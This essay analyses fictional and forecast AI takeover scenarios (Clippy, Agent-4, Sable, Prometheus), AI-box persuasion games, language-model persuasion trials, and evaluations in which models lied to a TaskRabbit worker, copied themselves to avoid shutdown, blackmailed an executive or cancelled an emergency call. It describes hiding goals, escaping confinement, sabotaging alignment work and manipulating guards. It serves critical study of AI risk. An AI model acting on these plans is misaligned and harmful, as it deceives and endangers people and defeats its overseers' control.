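| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, at first with a lot of human help | Such a system is possible, and somebody builds it |
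| Recursive self-improvement | The AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, and each improvement helps it find the next | Improvements don't become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them |
| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and aims, escapes if it is confined, and gathers money, computers and helpers | It has a goal that people would oppose, and they can't see what it is thinking or doing |
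| Overt implementation | The AI no longer needs secrecy and pursues its goal openly | No person or machine is strong enough to stop it |

In this scenario, Bostrom assumes that the AI wants to seize power and asks how it could. He discusses why it might want to in his chapter on the convergence thesis. A reader who finds all four stages feasible has therefore learned something about what an AI could do, but not about whether it would want to seize power.

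To carry out the plan, the AI uses what Bostrom calls superpowers. An AI has three of these (improving its own intelligence, technological research and making money) only if it substantially outperforms the rest of civilisation combined. For the other three (strategy, social manipulation and hacking), it is compared with its opponents, such as the people it is trying to influence. Bostrom thinks an AI that began with only some of these powers could use them to acquire the rest.

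Social manipulation matters most when the AI has no body and no internet connection. It might talk its guards into connecting it, then persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. Bostrom thinks one compliant accomplice would probably be enough. In a plan he credits to Yudkowsky, the AI has to find one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing some laboratory work. Bostrom points out that this step takes no more than human intelligence, since people trick strangers online every day.

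The last stage could begin with an attack on humanity. But if the AI were certain that nobody could interfere, it might not target people at all. They could still die as a side effect of its covering their habitat with solar panels, reactors and launch sites, just as the enchanted broom flooded the workshop by fetching water.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in the reading-group post, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans command of the planet. Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size came before humans and had no such effect, and he suggests that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

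Davis's objection is strongest against the move from the second stage to the fourth, since even a brilliant designer has to run experiments and build factories. The objection would be less reassuring if people owe their power mainly to passing on knowledge, as a participant in the reading group suggested they might. A machine trained on most of what people have written would start with much of that knowledge, and its copies could share discoveries faster than people can.

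### Consent and trust

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is based on the children's series *My Little Pony*. A games company builds an AI, which readers call CelestAI, to run an online pony game, where it appears as Princess Celestia. Its goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies, and its maker forbids it to alter anyone's mind without consent. CelestAI develops a brain scan that destroys the brain but lets it recreate the person as a pony in a simulated world. It can satisfy people's values far better there, so it wants everyone to move, but each person has to agree first.

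The rule prevents CelestAI from forcing anyone to move, but it also gives it a reason to influence their decision. People will agree once moving seems better than staying, so CelestAI can make the simulated world more attractive, let the real one become less attractive, or wait for the moment when a person is most likely to give in. It knows its players well from the game. As people leave, their workplaces close and their friends are left lonely, which makes the next person more likely to agree. Eventually the holdouts agree too. CelestAI takes the Earth apart to build computers and spreads through space, where it also uses up alien life that doesn't fit its definition of human.

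CelestAI can do most of this by telling people the truth, since the simulated world is pleasant. It still manipulates them in the broad sense, because it controls their options and when they choose. To prevent this, a designer would have to specify the conditions under which consent is valid, which is much harder than just requiring consent.

In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), based on Bostrom's thought experiment, the player is the AI. It starts by making paperclips one click at a time and selling them. Its human supervisors allow it more processors and memory as their trust in it grows. The player earns trust by reaching production targets and giving the supervisors money, and later by curing cancer, bringing about world peace, ending global warming and curing male baldness, which earns the most trust of these four achievements.

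A player with 100 units of trust to spend can release a fleet of "HypnoDrones" that brings humanity under the AI's control. The trust counter then disappears, because nobody's trust matters any more. The player turns the Earth and then the rest of the universe into paperclips, ending with 30 septendecillion paperclips (a 3 followed by 55 zeros).

The AI does cure cancer, and its supervisors are right to think it has done a great deal of good, but they are wrong to treat this as evidence of what it will do when it no longer needs them. How people play the game is not evidence about machines, though, because players have to release the drones to see the rest of the game and know that nobody will get hurt.

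### A model that suspects it is Clippy

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story about an AI takeover that happens within weeks. He wanted to use only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger, and linked many passages to research papers.

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an overnight training run because a reviewer has asked for error bars. The run is too small to fall under an international agreement that requires a month's notice and ethics board approval. The system in training, HQU, learns to play games, predict text and use websites. At three in the morning, with nobody watching, it acquires a concept of itself as an agent in the world. It then reads an old web page about the treacherous turn, written as a dialogue with an evil paperclip-making AI called Clippy. HQU has learned to predict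 text by imitating whoever wrote it or appears in it, and it notices that Clippy's situation closely resembles its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy.

HQU then imagines that Clippy, the dialogue's villain, would eventually seize the computers that hold its reward score, set the score as high as possible and take over the world so that nobody could ever lower it. If HQU's ordinary work earns a reward of 1, a 0.001% chance of a reward above 100,000 is worth more, and the reward HQU imagines is astronomical. So it starts to favour actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack.

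HQU also treats its new preference for Clippy's actions as evidence that it is Clippy, and raises the probability to 0.1%. The figure keeps climbing. At the rate Gwern gives, one unit of log odds per hour, it would pass 50% in about seven hours if he means natural logarithms. Before then, HQU exploits a weakness in a website that it can reach during training and copies itself to a computer outside the company. Since a safe AI would not have done that, HQU concludes that it is Clippy.

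HQU's reasoning here is faulty. It leans towards hacking because of a calculation about reward, and it would have done the same calculation whether or not it was "really" Clippy, so the result isn't evidence either way. But the mistake makes little practical difference, since an AI that behaves like Clippy because it suspects it is Clippy is just as dangerous as one that has always been Clippy. HQU wants reward throughout and never comes to care about paperclips. It takes from the dialogue only a plan for getting more reward.

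LessWrong readers questioned HQU's plan in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. mlogan asked why HQU couldn't equally have read about aligned AI and inferred that it was aligned, and argued that trying good behaviour first would be safer, since HQU could still take over later. Yitz wondered whether someone could win HQU over by writing a story in which a friendly AI receives an even larger reward. In a comment apparently written for future AIs to read, Iceman insisted that people are much more likely to build CelestAI than Clippy. jbash replied that CelestAI would be "a relatively good outcome as possibilities go".

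One reader also objected that training reinforces whatever actions earned reward in the past, which doesn't obviously produce a system that calculates and pursues future reward. Gwern does little to establish that HQU would want reward for its own sake, and if it didn't, an astronomical reward would give it no reason to escape.

After escaping, Clippy doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. If nobody has, its best strategy is to lie low for years, but if somebody has, it must act before they destroy its only copy. It thinks it has probably gone unnoticed, but it can't be certain and the rewards are enormous, so it acts at once. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes.

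Clippy steals cryptocurrency, rents computers while posing as a customer on video calls, and spreads to a billion devices. Then it manipulates people on a large scale. It publishes inflammatory remarks in the names of researchers who might expose it, so that their employers fire them. It draws other people into ideologies tailored to each of them, and blackmails some who resist. It builds models of presidents from everything they have said online, then tests messages on the models until it finds one that works.

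A carefully constrained AI at a government laboratory recognises the danger and tells its overseers to push the red button. They are middle managers with no authority to push it, so they rerun the analysis to make sure, and Clippy destroys the laboratory before they finish. Within a month it has killed humanity with tiny self-replicating machines. Like the broom that kept fetching water, Clippy can't be completely sure it has finished. The universe might contain someone else, so it turns its attention to the stars.

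### Prometheus

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a takeover story in which people do the deceiving, using an AI that remains confined. A secretive group called the Omega team builds Prometheus, an AI that excels at designing AI, and keeps it off the internet. The team uses it to earn money, first from small online jobs and then from animated films, and hides its own role behind a network of companies. The team's news channels win the public's trust and gradually change how people vote, until the Omegas control the world.

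Later in the book, Tegmark considers how Prometheus might escape. He gives it the goal of helping humanity flourish and has it pursue that goal as fast as possible. He compares it to an adult whom five-year-olds have locked in a cell and ordered to save the world. Teaching the children through the bars to carry out every step would be painfully slow, so even an adult who loved them would want to get out.

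In one of Tegmark's escape stories, Prometheus chooses a team member named Steve, whose wife has died. It imitates her face and voice, and persuades Steve that it could restore more of her if he connected her old laptop. He does, and Prometheus uses it to escape. People lose control of their future. Tegmark describes a dozen possible aftermaths, including several utopias, a world in which AI keeps people as zoo animals, and extinction.

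The escape depends above all on Steve, who has to break rules he understands for a machine he knows is imitating his wife. Grief makes this believable for one man, but the Omegas could have required two people to approve every connection. The opening story depends more on outsiders failing to work out where the films, inventions and money are coming from.

### Agent-4

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It is a month-by-month scenario about a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. By September 2027 it has hundreds of thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4, which together make about a year's worth of progress in AI research every week.

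Agent-4's goals are a by-product of its training. It wants to succeed at tasks and to advance AI, and it treats safety rules much as a profit-seeking executive treats regulations. OpenBrain has asked it to align its successor, Agent-5, with the company's wishes, but Agent-4 secretly plans to align Agent-5 with itself. The researchers grow suspicious when its alignment work improves after they add random noise to its network, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Tools for reading its internal states suggest that it has been thinking about deceiving them.

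An oversight committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote an ending for each decision. In one, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. Politicians and executives find the successor, Agent-5, so useful that they keep giving it more authority, so it never has to break out. It secretly makes a deal with China's AI, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and confirms that it has been lying. The company goes back to an older system and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group holds a great deal of power.

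The scenario depends most on the speed of automated research. When research advances by a year's progress each week, the people in charge can't check the work, and they could lose their lead if they paused for a few months. If research were ten times slower, they would have many more chances to notice what Agent-4 was doing and correct it.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. Every forecast in the update is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. The forecasts now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost every task before 2028.

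Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. This supports the part of the scenario that the rest most depends on. It is much weaker evidence on whether an automated researcher would have goals of its own and conceal them, so someone could accept the new dates and still expect the researcher to be loyal.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, to an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 processors to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable has a long-term memory, gets better the more processors it uses, and does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read.

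Sable, like the superintelligence in the book's general argument, has strange preferences that its makers never intended. During the night it works out that it could satisfy them better if it were free of Galvanic's control. It realises that the company will train it further on the night's work, so it shapes that work to make the training preserve its intentions. Galvanic sees progress in mathematics and releases the model to customers. Copies of Sable then cooperate in secret, and one of them escapes the company's control.

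For a long time, Sable needs people to run factories and power stations. It steals and earns money, hires workers who don't know who is employing them, and befriends lonely people who will do it favours. It eventually causes a pandemic that leaves survivors with cancer, so that governments give AI more and more computers and laboratories to search for cures. When it no longer needs people, it remakes the planet for its own purposes, and nobody survives.

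The scenario depends mostly on that first night, when Sable has only hours to form a plan against its makers, predict how future training will change it, and influence that training without anyone noticing. If it failed at any of these, Galvanic might train the plan away before Sable could act on it. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nothing like Sable's plot is known to have happened. But a mathematician guided that work for months, so it was quite unlike Sable's unsupervised night.

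### Does the detail help?

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an experiment with professional forecasters in the summer of 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates averaged 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first, although the second scenario required an invasion as well as a suspension. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

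A takeover scenario gives a reason for every step. A reader who finds each step believable could easily conclude that the ending is likely, even if the whole sequence is as improbable as Yudkowsky's plot with ten turns.

The scenarios' writers reply that they aren't predicting the details. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on them, since they are unknowable and meant only as illustrations. He argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so in his view it could succeed at least as quickly as in his scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares also present Sable's story as one possible path. They compare it to chess, where nobody can predict each move a top program will make against an amateur, but anyone can predict who will win. Kokotajlo and colleagues call *AI 2027* their best guess. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it and offered prizes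 for scenarios that disagreed with theirs.

These replies are right that a takeover by some route is more likely than a takeover by any particular one. If 20 independent routes each have a 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. But Clippy, Agent-4 and Sable all begin as AIs with goals that people would oppose but fail to detect in time. If there is a 20% chance of such an AI, and each route then has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of a takeover is about 13%, and adding routes could never raise it above 20%. The chess comparison has the same limitation, because it begins with a program that is already playing against us.

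Bostrom also stipulates that his AI wouldn't choose a plan that people today could see was bound to fail. On this view, a reader who finds a flaw in a scenario has shown only that the AI would do something else. This is reasonable for a machine much more intelligent than its critics. But if flaws in a scenario don't count against the conclusion, a lack of obvious flaws shouldn't count much in its favour. The argument also requires that some plan would work, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that one exists.

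Gwern tried to make his story more than an illustration by citing research. He hoped readers would take its technical language for nonsense, then follow the links and discover that much of it was real. On LessWrong, Jiro called the result a "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which someone makes more weak points than anyone has time to answer. Another commenter, jbash, thought this unfair because Gwern was supporting the steps of a single argument, not piling up unrelated points.

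Gwern cited MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, for the claim that a neural network can learn to search through possible moves internally. LGS checked the link and objected that MuZero's programmers had built the search in. A reader called nostalgebraist replied that the network learns to predict the results of that search and so might also have learned to search for itself. LGS answered that this was only a possibility, and that a network able to beat people at Go without the built-in search would be better evidence. The citation therefore supports the claim less strongly than a casual reader might suppose, though the claim could still be true.

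Other readers criticized parts of the plot that they knew about professionally. Clippy gets its first money by exploiting a flaw in a type of system that a cryptography researcher said nobody would build, because it would take minutes or hours to do what normally takes a second. Gwern replied that cryptocurrency developers make terrible design decisions all the time. The researcher, who had also written programs for supercomputers, thought it absurd that Clippy could run at anything like its original speed on scattered machines. Someone else asked how Clippy could build new technology without factories. When Gwern pointed to the plagues and nuclear war in the story, another reader answered that killing everyone would be easier than keeping power stations and chip factories running alone afterwards.

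Replacing the cryptocurrency flaw with an ordinary theft would fix that part of the story, but the objections about speed and factories are harder to answer, because every fast takeover needs computing power and machinery. Even perfect citations could have shown only that each element existed, not that the elements would combine as they do in the story. One reader who knew most of the papers still couldn't work out how HQU's parts fit together.

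Davidmanheim defended the story on different grounds. He wrote that it was meant to show that nearly every objection to the idea of AI becoming unsafe fails, not that this failure was likely. Clippy's video calls do counter the objection that an AI would be harmless because it has no body, but the story is not evidence against the objection that a takeover would be very hard, because Gwern decides which obstacles Clippy gets past.

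*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is easier to check than Gwern's Clippy story because it gives months for its events. Readers can compare its account of 2025 and 2026 with what companies actually built. Gwern sets his story in "20XX", so readers have no specific year to check.

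## Whether a confined AI could talk its way out

Tegmark's Prometheus escapes because Steve connects a laptop, and Ava escapes in *Ex Machina* because Caleb reprograms the doors. Steve and Caleb give in because the writers chose that outcome. Since 2002, a few people have played the part of the AI to test whether a real person would give in. More recently, researchers have run large trials of how well language models persuade people, but the people in those trials had nothing to guard.

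### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky kept hearing that developers could make a dangerous AI safe by sealing it in hardware and letting it communicate only by text with its programmers. He answered that a machine much smarter than any human would persuade them to let it out. When people said they couldn't imagine anything it could say to change their minds, he offered to play the AI while they played the "gatekeeper", who can release it. They would talk by text for at least two hours, and he would pay them $10 if they still refused to let the AI out.

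The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after two sessions make the gatekeeper's job look easy. Gatekeepers have to keep talking until time is up, but they can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count, and neither does accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. Some rules help the AI player. Gatekeepers can't consult anyone, and they have to accept the AI player's account of what happens in the story, so a cure for cancer works if the AI player says it does. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree.

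Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, with $10 at stake. David McFadzean was the second, that July, with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that both let him out.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, after checking that the gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. The first gatekeeper let him out, but the next two did not, and he stopped because he didn't like what losing did to him. The gatekeeper who gave in later wrote that they had decided beforehand not to care about the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

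That doubt is reasonable, but five games are too few to confirm it. If money made no difference and three of the five games were bound to end in a release, there would still be a 30% chance that both cheap games were among the three.

### Other players

Other people have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes getting out in a 2013 game against the gatekeeper SoundLogic, after losing an earlier attempt. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that gatekeepers had to read the AI's arguments and couldn't browse other websites during the game, but still thought gatekeepers should win in all but rare cases.

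*AI Box Experiment Update #3* records that Tuxedage then lost two games for money. The gatekeepers paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if they let the AI out. One of them, Alexei, had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%, and the other, who was anonymous, had put it at less than 1%. Both held out, but said afterwards that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Tuxedage had been too confident, predicting a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the other gatekeeper. If those forecasts had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been only 1.5%. However, Tuxedage made the forecast about Alexei before agreeing to a rule change that favoured Alexei.

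Justin Corwin played the largest set of games. According to LessWrong's article on AI boxing, he played the AI in 26 sessions with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. These games are the hardest to use as evidence, partly because the article gives no figure for his successes and reports only that he got out many times but not every time.

In a more recent game, Datawitch, a software engineer who had thought it impossible to lose as gatekeeper, gave in after about four hours. Datawitch writes in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* that no money was at stake and that the AI player, Ra, was a housemate. Datawitch came away convinced that people's minds are easier to break into than they suppose. Several readers remained confident that they would win. One offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 on holding out as gatekeeper, and predicted that nobody would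 accept.

### What the games can show

Russell, McFadzean and Datawitch were all sure they would refuse, and all three gave in. These games are good evidence that you can't rule out an argument that would persuade you just because you can't think of one. Alexei, who won, drew the same conclusion.

The games can't show how often a guard would give in. The gatekeepers were volunteers, most of them already interested in AI risk, and in the early games Yudkowsky accepted only people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Players may also be more likely to write about a game when the AI is released, because a refusal is less surprising and less interesting. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper and never reported it. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

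Secrecy makes the releases harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that people couldn't read a transcript and say they would have resisted that particular argument. But without a transcript, nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to the AI's arguments, took a private bribe, or thought a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously. Someone trustworthy can read the transcript and report only whether the players kept to the rules, as other people did for two of Tuxedage's games. This rules out some kinds of cheating, but a reader still can't be sure why the gatekeeper gave in.

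The other big difference from a real case is that the gatekeeper knew a person was playing the AI and that letting Ra out endangered nobody. A real guard would have far more reason to refuse, but a real AI would have advantages that the game removes. It could spend months on the task, offer a cure that actually worked, or trick the guard without asking for permission to leave. As a test of Yudkowsky's claim, the game is more informative when the AI player wins. If a human can persuade a guard, a much smarter machine probably can too, but the machine might still succeed where a human fails.

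### How far language models move opinions

Trials of language models avoid several of these problems because researchers randomly assign people to conversations and include a comparison group. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against another person or against GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

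When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. In other words, ignoring ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of comparisons between a debate of each kind. The average difference was only 0.36 on the five-point scale. Without the details, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. On the topics where opinions were strongest, it had no significant advantage even with the details.

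Salvi and colleagues had also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. Correcting the error raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the trial doesn't establish that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

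Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that using personal details about the listener adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tested, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values.

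Combining the most effective methods would move opinions by an estimated total of about 16 points, or 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the trials, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since another model told to make things up produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. A model could therefore mislead a guard just by making many claims, without aiming to deceive.

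### Experts against AI

Newer models can out-persuade people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with five groups of human persuaders. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave most of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

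| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

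This suggests that anyone confining an AI could take the easy precaution of limiting how much it can write and how fast. The limit would make it about as persuasive as a very good debater, at least if it were no better at arguing than the models in the trial. The AI could still be dangerous, since the people who got out of the box in Yudkowsky's game were also typing at human speed.

### Getting people to act

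To release a confined AI, a guard has to act, not just change an opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a model could get people to act. The study involved 14,779 adults in the UK and eight real petitions, which people signed with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

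The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Relying on information was among the best ways to change minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they wanted to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on giving. The AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

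### From a signature to an open door

None of these participants had promised to refuse. Nobody had warned them that the other party wanted something from them, and by agreeing they would give up at most a few pounds and an email address. A guard, by contrast, knows the AI may want to get out, has orders not to release it, and could lose a job or do great harm by giving in.

A shift of several points in average opinion is weak evidence of whether a particular guard would release the AI. Suppose a guard's willingness to release it runs from 0 to 100, and the guard does so only at 90 or above. If a conversation adds 14 points, a guard who starts at 5 ends at only 19. Only a guard who starts at 76 or above would release it. The petition results are consistent with this, since the extra signatures came mainly from people who were already sympathetic. An AI would do best to look for a guard who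 already doubts that it should be locked up.

But an average can hide a few people who move much further than the rest, and the AI may need only one of them. It may also get many chances. If a guard had a 1% chance of giving in on each shift, the chance of a release within 100 shifts would be 63%. Requiring two guards to agree would cut that to about 1%. Both figures assume that each decision is independent, which is unlikely. A guard who refuses once will probably refuse again, and an argument that works on one guard may well work on a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Their trials also leave out threats, including the blackmail that some models have attempted in other tests.

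The scenario of a confined AI has become less realistic. Datawitch points out that OpenAI and Google connected their models to the internet within months of launching them. A reader replied that employees still have to decide whether a new model is safe to release, partly by reading what it writes, and that they may be too sure nobody could talk them into a wrong decision. Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, these employees can also consult colleagues and test results.

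A trial could come much closer to the guard's situation. Researchers could recruit people who hadn't asked to play a persuasion game, tell them that an AI would try to talk them into breaking a rule, and promise them several weeks' pay for keeping it. They would randomly assign some guards to spend several days talking to a model that was trying to get out, and the rest to one that wasn't. Independent reviewers would read every transcript.

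If none of 300 guards gave in to the model that was trying to get out, the true rate for guards like them would probably be below 1%. If 30 gave in, and hardly anyone in the comparison group broke the rule, it would be hard to keep treating a forewarned person's refusal as a reliable safeguard, even against that model. A low rate would be less informative about the much smarter machine in Yudkowsky's claim, but researchers could repeat the trial with each new generation of models to see whether the rate was rising.

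## How language models behave in similar situations

In the persuasion trials, models tried to change people's minds because researchers had told them to. Other researchers have given models a different task in which lying or making a threat would help, and watched whether the models did so. The most famous case is from 2023.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told the story on television and in *The New York Times*. In his version, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots. GPT-4 couldn't, so it went to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker believed it and helped. Harari concludes that AI can already manipulate people.

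In Quanta Magazine, Amanda Gefter compared this story with the transcript and found it wildly misleading. The transcript is in *The TaskRabbit example*, by the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and the fake name Mary Brown. Using TaskRabbit was not GPT-4's idea. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the results in text. When a CAPTCHA stopped it from logging in to the new account, GPT-4 planned to give the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a sentence pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

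The worker solved one puzzle before asking about robots. GPT-4 then reasoned, without help, that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The worker accepted the excuse and solved a second puzzle, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a tip before entering the answer, and by then the puzzle had expired. OpenAI's published description omits this ending and finishes with the line "The human then provides the results," which the journalist Joseph Cox quoted in Vice.

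Gefter thinks the lie is unremarkable. A chatbot produces plausible text, and the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor sight, so poor sight is a likely excuse for a woman named Mary Brown to give. That may well explain why GPT-4 chose it. It doesn't make the answer an innocent mistake, because GPT-4 had just written that it needed to hide something, and the false belief helped it with its task. The fake name was a strong hint that it should pass for human, though nobody told it to lie. One lie in one heavily assisted run is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone to complete a task, but not of how often it would.

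The researchers had given GPT-4 an open-ended overall objective, autonomous replication and adaptation, which means gathering resources, making copies of itself and dealing with obstacles. But GPT-4 told the lie to complete a small task that would have ended as soon as it logged in.

Gefter has a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton told an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to die. Gefter traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI. The researchers told the model to advance renewable energy around the world "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email saying that the company no longer shared that aim and would shut the model down, along with information on how the model might copy itself. Hinton told Gefter that he had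 relied on a different document, and said that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

Gefter is right that the model hadn't developed a wish to live, but the convergence thesis doesn't require one. This test gave the model an open-ended goal, and the model tried to survive in order to pursue it. The test is weak evidence mainly because the email nearly told the model what to do.

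### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study, led by Aengus Lynch, of 16 models from several companies. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a scenario in which a model oversees email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge, which has told it to serve American interests. The model learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to replace it with a system that has different goals, and that he is having an affair. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Summit Bridge's other decision-makers are out of reach and that the model has reason to think arguing with them would be useless.

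In a second, more extreme scenario, Kyle is stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Five models did the following in 100 runs of each scenario.

| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
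| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Some models behaved much better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the call, and GPT-4.5 cancelled it in 7% of runs. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original blackmail scenario, so the researchers tested them on an adapted one, in which o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed in 12%.

In comparison runs without a threat to the model or its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. For the emergency-call test, the researchers kept only models that cancelled the call in at most 1% of runs when they had no reason to want Kyle dead. DeepSeek-R1 met that condition, yet it cancelled the call in 94% of runs when his death would help it. Its behaviour followed the incentive rather than chance, as the convergence thesis would lead one to expect.

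Serving American interests is an open-ended goal, since a country's interests can always be served further. But the models don't seem to have needed an open-ended goal to behave harmfully. According to Lynch, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, either a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement was enough on its own.

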